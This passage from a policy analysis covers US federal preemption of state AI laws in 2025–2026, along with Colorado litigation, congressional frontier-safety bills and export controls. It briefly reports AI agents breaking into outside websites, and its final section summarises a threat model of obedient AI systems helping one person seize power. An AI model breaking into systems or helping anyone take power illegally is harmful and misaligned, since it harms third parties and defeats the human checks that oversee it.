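The order also directs White House advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. This directive led to the legislative framework of March 2026. The draft must not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, most rules for data centres and computing infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. It may also exempt other topics. These exceptions cover only the proposal to Congress, so they do not stop the Task Force from suing over a child safety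 law or Commerce from listing one. Bullock thinks they may indicate which laws officials prefer to leave alone, but states cannot enforce the exceptions.

### Colorado's law in court

The order names only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024. The law required developers and users of certain AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and to keep extensive records of their efforts. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the law but later supported federal preemption, partly to get rid of it.

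On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the law before it took effect (*xAI v. Weiser*). The complaint cited the December 2025 order and the March framework, according to *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026). On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which limits when a state can treat people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex.

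The department argued equal protection, which is not one of the two grounds named in the order. That argument suits a challenge to a law about discrimination between groups, but it would be much harder to use against a law that requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan. A victory in Colorado would therefore have posed little threat to SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

A pause in enforcement followed, and Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189. That made a ruling on the original law unlikely, since courts rarely decide challenges to repealed statutes. The administration got much of what it wanted without establishing that the order's legal theories would hold up in court.

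The lawsuit's effect is hard to judge because Colorado politicians had debated changes to the law for years and the governor already wanted them. The federal intervention probably strengthened the case for acting quickly, but the state might have narrowed the law anyway.

In its July proposal, the FTC treats Colorado's revised law as a possible source of hidden distortion, because developers could still be liable for some discrimination caused by their customers' use of AI. A developer worried about liability might alter its model's answers on hiring or lending. Colorado could therefore still face a federal challenge despite scaling back its law, though the FTC has not tested its theory in court.

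xAI has also sued over Minnesota's ban on nude deepfakes, according to Truthout's *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for Woke AI*. In both states a company went to court first. It is not clear that the Justice Department has since started a case of its own against a state AI law.

### Do threats alone deter states?

Ko and Stroud argue that the order can work without a court victory. They call its approach "managed federalism," in which states keep the legal power to regulate AI, but the prospect of lawsuits and lost funding discourages them from using it. Courts have little to review when legislators quietly drop a bill, as when companies give in early.

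A Utah bill by Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. It passed a committee unanimously, then failed after federal officials and industry groups opposed it. In Arizona, legislators had shown interest in a proposal to require labels on misleading AI-generated media, but work stopped after the order. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) found in March that some Republican legislators were holding back on AI safety bills for fear of angering the White House.

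These cases make deterrence plausible, but other explanations are possible. Many bills fail after a good start. Industry opposition might have been enough to stop Utah's bill, and federal officials also lobbied against it directly, so its failure doesn't show how much effect the order had. Ko and Stroud took part in the early Arizona discussions, so they know the proposal well but also have a stake in how its failure is explained. They say only that the order may have been part of the reason.

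The Associated Press reported in June 2026 that states were introducing more AI bills than before, but Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, also describes legislators replacing broad proposals with narrower ones. The increase does not necessarily mean more regulation, because the new bills may require less of companies and the count excludes bills that legislators never wrote. Governors had also blocked or derailed some of the broader bills as too burdensome, so the White House was not the only reason to narrow them.

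Enacted laws are a better measure. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1, compared with 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. That is a tenth fewer laws and a quarter fewer states. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session, so the gap could have narrowed later in the year.

States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in BEAD funding, against $921 million for the rest, as would be expected if the broadband threat were driving the decline. But Brennen calculated that a single new law in California would reverse the pattern, to $874 million against $780 million. Party control made little difference. Among states under full Republican control, 61% had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

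The subjects of the laws changed more than the total. Broad bans on algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared, while states passed 28 laws on data centres and 14 on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. Of the chatbot laws, eight were in Republican-controlled states and six in Democratic-controlled ones. Child safety and data centres are both on the order's list of exceptions, but rising electricity bills and the dangers of chatbots had given legislators reasons to act regardless of the order.

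Democratic-led states continued to enact frontier safety laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois all have them, and the Illinois law adds yearly outside audits. When Trump signed the order, Bullock predicted that wealthy Democratic states could afford to resist, while smaller Republican states might avoid a fight over federal money. The pattern fits that prediction, but it also fits ordinary party differences over regulation. The order probably discouraged some developer regulation, especially in Republican states, without stopping states from regulating AI.

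States can also act through the courts, because the order does not prevent a state attorney general from suing an AI company. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, eleven months after Trump signed the order.

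## Congress, and whether this amounts to executive dominance

Congress could settle most of the disputes over state AI laws by passing a statute. It has considered several proposals since the spring of 2025 and enacted none. Successive proposals would take less and less power from the states.

### Votes and bills, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate planned to pass the bill by a simple majority, using a budget procedure that excludes provisions with little bearing on federal money. In June the Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition for states to receive money from BEAD, the federal broadband programme, according to the AI newsletter Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

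The Senate was less united than that count suggests. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the push for the moratorium, had negotiated a shorter version with a Republican opponent, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. After the deal failed, Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

Supporters of preemption tried again by seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the plan in November 2025, but House Republican leaders left preemption out in early December after members of both parties objected. Neither chamber voted on the proposal. Trump signed his order against state AI laws on December 11, and a photograph in Lau, Tolentino and colleagues' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) shows Cruz beside him in the Oval Office.

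The White House published its legislative framework on March 20, 2026. It asked Congress to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and advised against creating a new federal AI regulator. These recommendations are not legally binding. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, noted in a summary of the law firm K&L Gates' analysis that companies' obligations still came from elsewhere, including whatever agencies did under the December order.

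On June 4 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have blocked state laws "specifically targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that states could neither pass such laws nor enforce existing ones. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire federally licensed auditors.

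The trade satisfied few safety advocates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

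Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, with three sponsors from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). It would have preempted only new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

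House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One AI bill that advanced in committee would write the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

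By December 4, three proposals led the debate, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Condition for release | Who tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
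| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined the new version | No binding federal safety standards | Licensed outside organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced its introduction on December 3 | Approval in advance | Outside organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft from two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy | Must meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the companies |

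The sponsors have little time, because bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. They would then have to reintroduce them in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers, and Trump could still veto whatever it passes.

### Silence and refusal

The failed attempts at preemption matter legally because of the 1952 steel seizure case. In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson described three situations. A president is strongest when acting with Congress's authorisation. When Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president's authority is uncertain. He is weakest when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will, because he can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. Truman's position was weak partly because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, letting presidents seize plants in labour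 disputes.

Critics of the December order can make a similar argument. Supporters proposed AI preemption twice in 2025, and Congress left it out both times. Those omissions are stronger evidence of what Congress wanted than silence on an issue it had never considered. The argument is strongest for broadband money. In July the Senate removed a provision that tied BEAD funds to state AI laws, and five months later Trump told NTIA, which runs BEAD, to tie some of those funds to state AI laws.

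The administration can reasonably reply that the House passed the moratorium, and that senators may have objected to its length, wording or place in a budget bill. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV* (1990), the Supreme Court warned that failed proposals are poor evidence of what Congress wants, because they can fail for many reasons. Declining to ban state laws also does not forbid the Justice Department to challenge them in court. The Senate vote is therefore a weak argument against the AI Litigation Task Force. It is a stronger argument against an agency that claims an old statute already gives it the power that Congress declined to grant.

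Export controls present a different problem because Congress has given the Commerce Department broad power over exports of sensitive technology. On June 12, 2026, the department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain his legal authority, the technical evidence and the review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August, five Democratic senators asked similar questions about restrictions on models, including whether officials would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States and how that would fit with existing law (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

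The dispute is over how much authority Congress has granted. Export law can apply to business within the United States because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national there may count as an export. A company that cannot reliably identify which users are foreign nationals might have to restrict a model for everyone.

### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

If Congress passed a statute authorising officials to block dangerous models, the president would move to the strongest of Jackson's positions, and companies would find it harder to argue that he had exceeded his authority. Congress could also decide when officials could use the power and for how long.

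The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how this could work. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as certain kinds of incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the limits:

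- A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90. Renewing a final order requires a fresh finding.
- The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
- Congress receives every order, along with reports twice a year on how the department uses the power.
- No other federal official may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

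The last limit would stop the White House from bypassing these procedures through another agency, but only when officials cite catastrophic risk. An official who instead cited foreign access to a model could still try to use export controls.

The regulator would also answer to the president. Under the July bill, the commerce secretary would appoint a new under secretary for AI security, who would write the rules, license auditors and receive incident reports. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill relies so heavily on an office it creates in one line of its definitions. An independent commission would once have been the obvious alternative, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress has been much less able to insulate one from the president.

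The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities and require them to keep humans in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. They also report that the commerce secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to begin. For much of that time, the secretary, a presidential appointee, could stop a model before the standards meant to guide such decisions took effect.

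Congress would keep control of the budget. The June House draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years, and Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* noted that the office has no funding without congressional approval. Without funding, even a well-drafted law would give the president a regulator with few staff to test models.

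### Is the president taking decisions that belong to Congress and the states?

Days before Trump signed the December order, Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, wrote that an executive order cannot preempt state legislation. He added that Congress could in theory do so, but that it had offered no coherent rules of its own, only a ban on state action that would amount to an amnesty for AI.

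The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that a series of administration steps on frontier models since April 2026 adds up to a licensing system in practice, although no single step creates one. It says the export controls contradicted the June 2 order, which had ruled out mandatory licensing less than two weeks earlier. Hashim and colleagues similarly describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement as in effect formalising the administration's current approach.

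The June export controls support this argument. The Commerce Department could impose them without a vote in Congress. A court could block them, but only if someone sued, and a company that wants its customers back may prefer to negotiate. Commerce could lift the controls itself, but Congress could overturn them only with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials who ignored their letters. The subpoenas should reveal more about how officials made these decisions, but they will not reverse them.

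DeSantis's complaint applies less easily to what followed the December order, because federal officials can sue or threaten to withhold a grant, but only the state's legislature, Congress or a court can remove a state law.

### Is he filling a gap?

The White House presents its actions as a response to a national problem that states cannot solve separately. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued in December 2025 that AI is plainly interstate commerce because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. He and Trump asked Congress to write a single national standard, which is evidence against the idea that the president wanted to replace Congress altogether.

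The national security argument changed during 2026. The Action Plan focused mainly on beating China. Bullock writes that the administration spent months dismissing security risks from AI and mostly trying to preempt state safety laws, then shifted its position after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities in April. States have no intelligence agencies to run classified tests, so there was a need for federal action, but Congress was slow to respond. The Senate was still on its August recess in early September, amid reports of AI agents breaking into outside websites (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

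Even in September, the administration was not asking for much regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

The gap is much less obvious for ordinary AI rules, because many states already had them. Trump also has some control over how long the gap lasts, because he can veto a standard Congress passes if he dislikes it and continue with his own measures.

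### Does power stay with the companies?

Many safety advocates worry more about companies that nobody controls than about an overbearing president. In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They welcomed companies' voluntary commitments but warned that the companies decide how far those commitments go. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) compared the situation to social media, where he thinks inaction in Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

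On December 3 the administration's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of their September accord, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is not binding, so a company could miss a deadline without breaking the law. Companies also decide when to start training a model and can withdraw a voluntary promise without permission.

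Companies are also trying to influence the statute. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. The second criticism assumes that the government already has some power to stop a release, as the June export controls suggest. Companies therefore decide whether to start most projects, but they can no longer be sure that officials won't restrict a finished model.

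### Control of much more capable AI

Who controls AI will matter more if it can replace large numbers of officials, soldiers and researchers. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how AI could help someone seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, three months before the Action Plan. They argue that leaders who want to seize power have always needed many people to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. AI systems that did the same work and obeyed one person would remove that check. Either a head of state or the head of an AI company could use such systems to seize power, so moving control from companies to the president would not remove the danger.

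They recommend sharing access to the most capable systems among several institutions and building AI that refuses to help anyone seize power illegally. By that standard, some of the least noticed parts of the administration's programme matter more. For example, GSA's draft contract clause included a term barring AI systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. GSA dropped the term in June, but no statute stops a later administration from reviving it.
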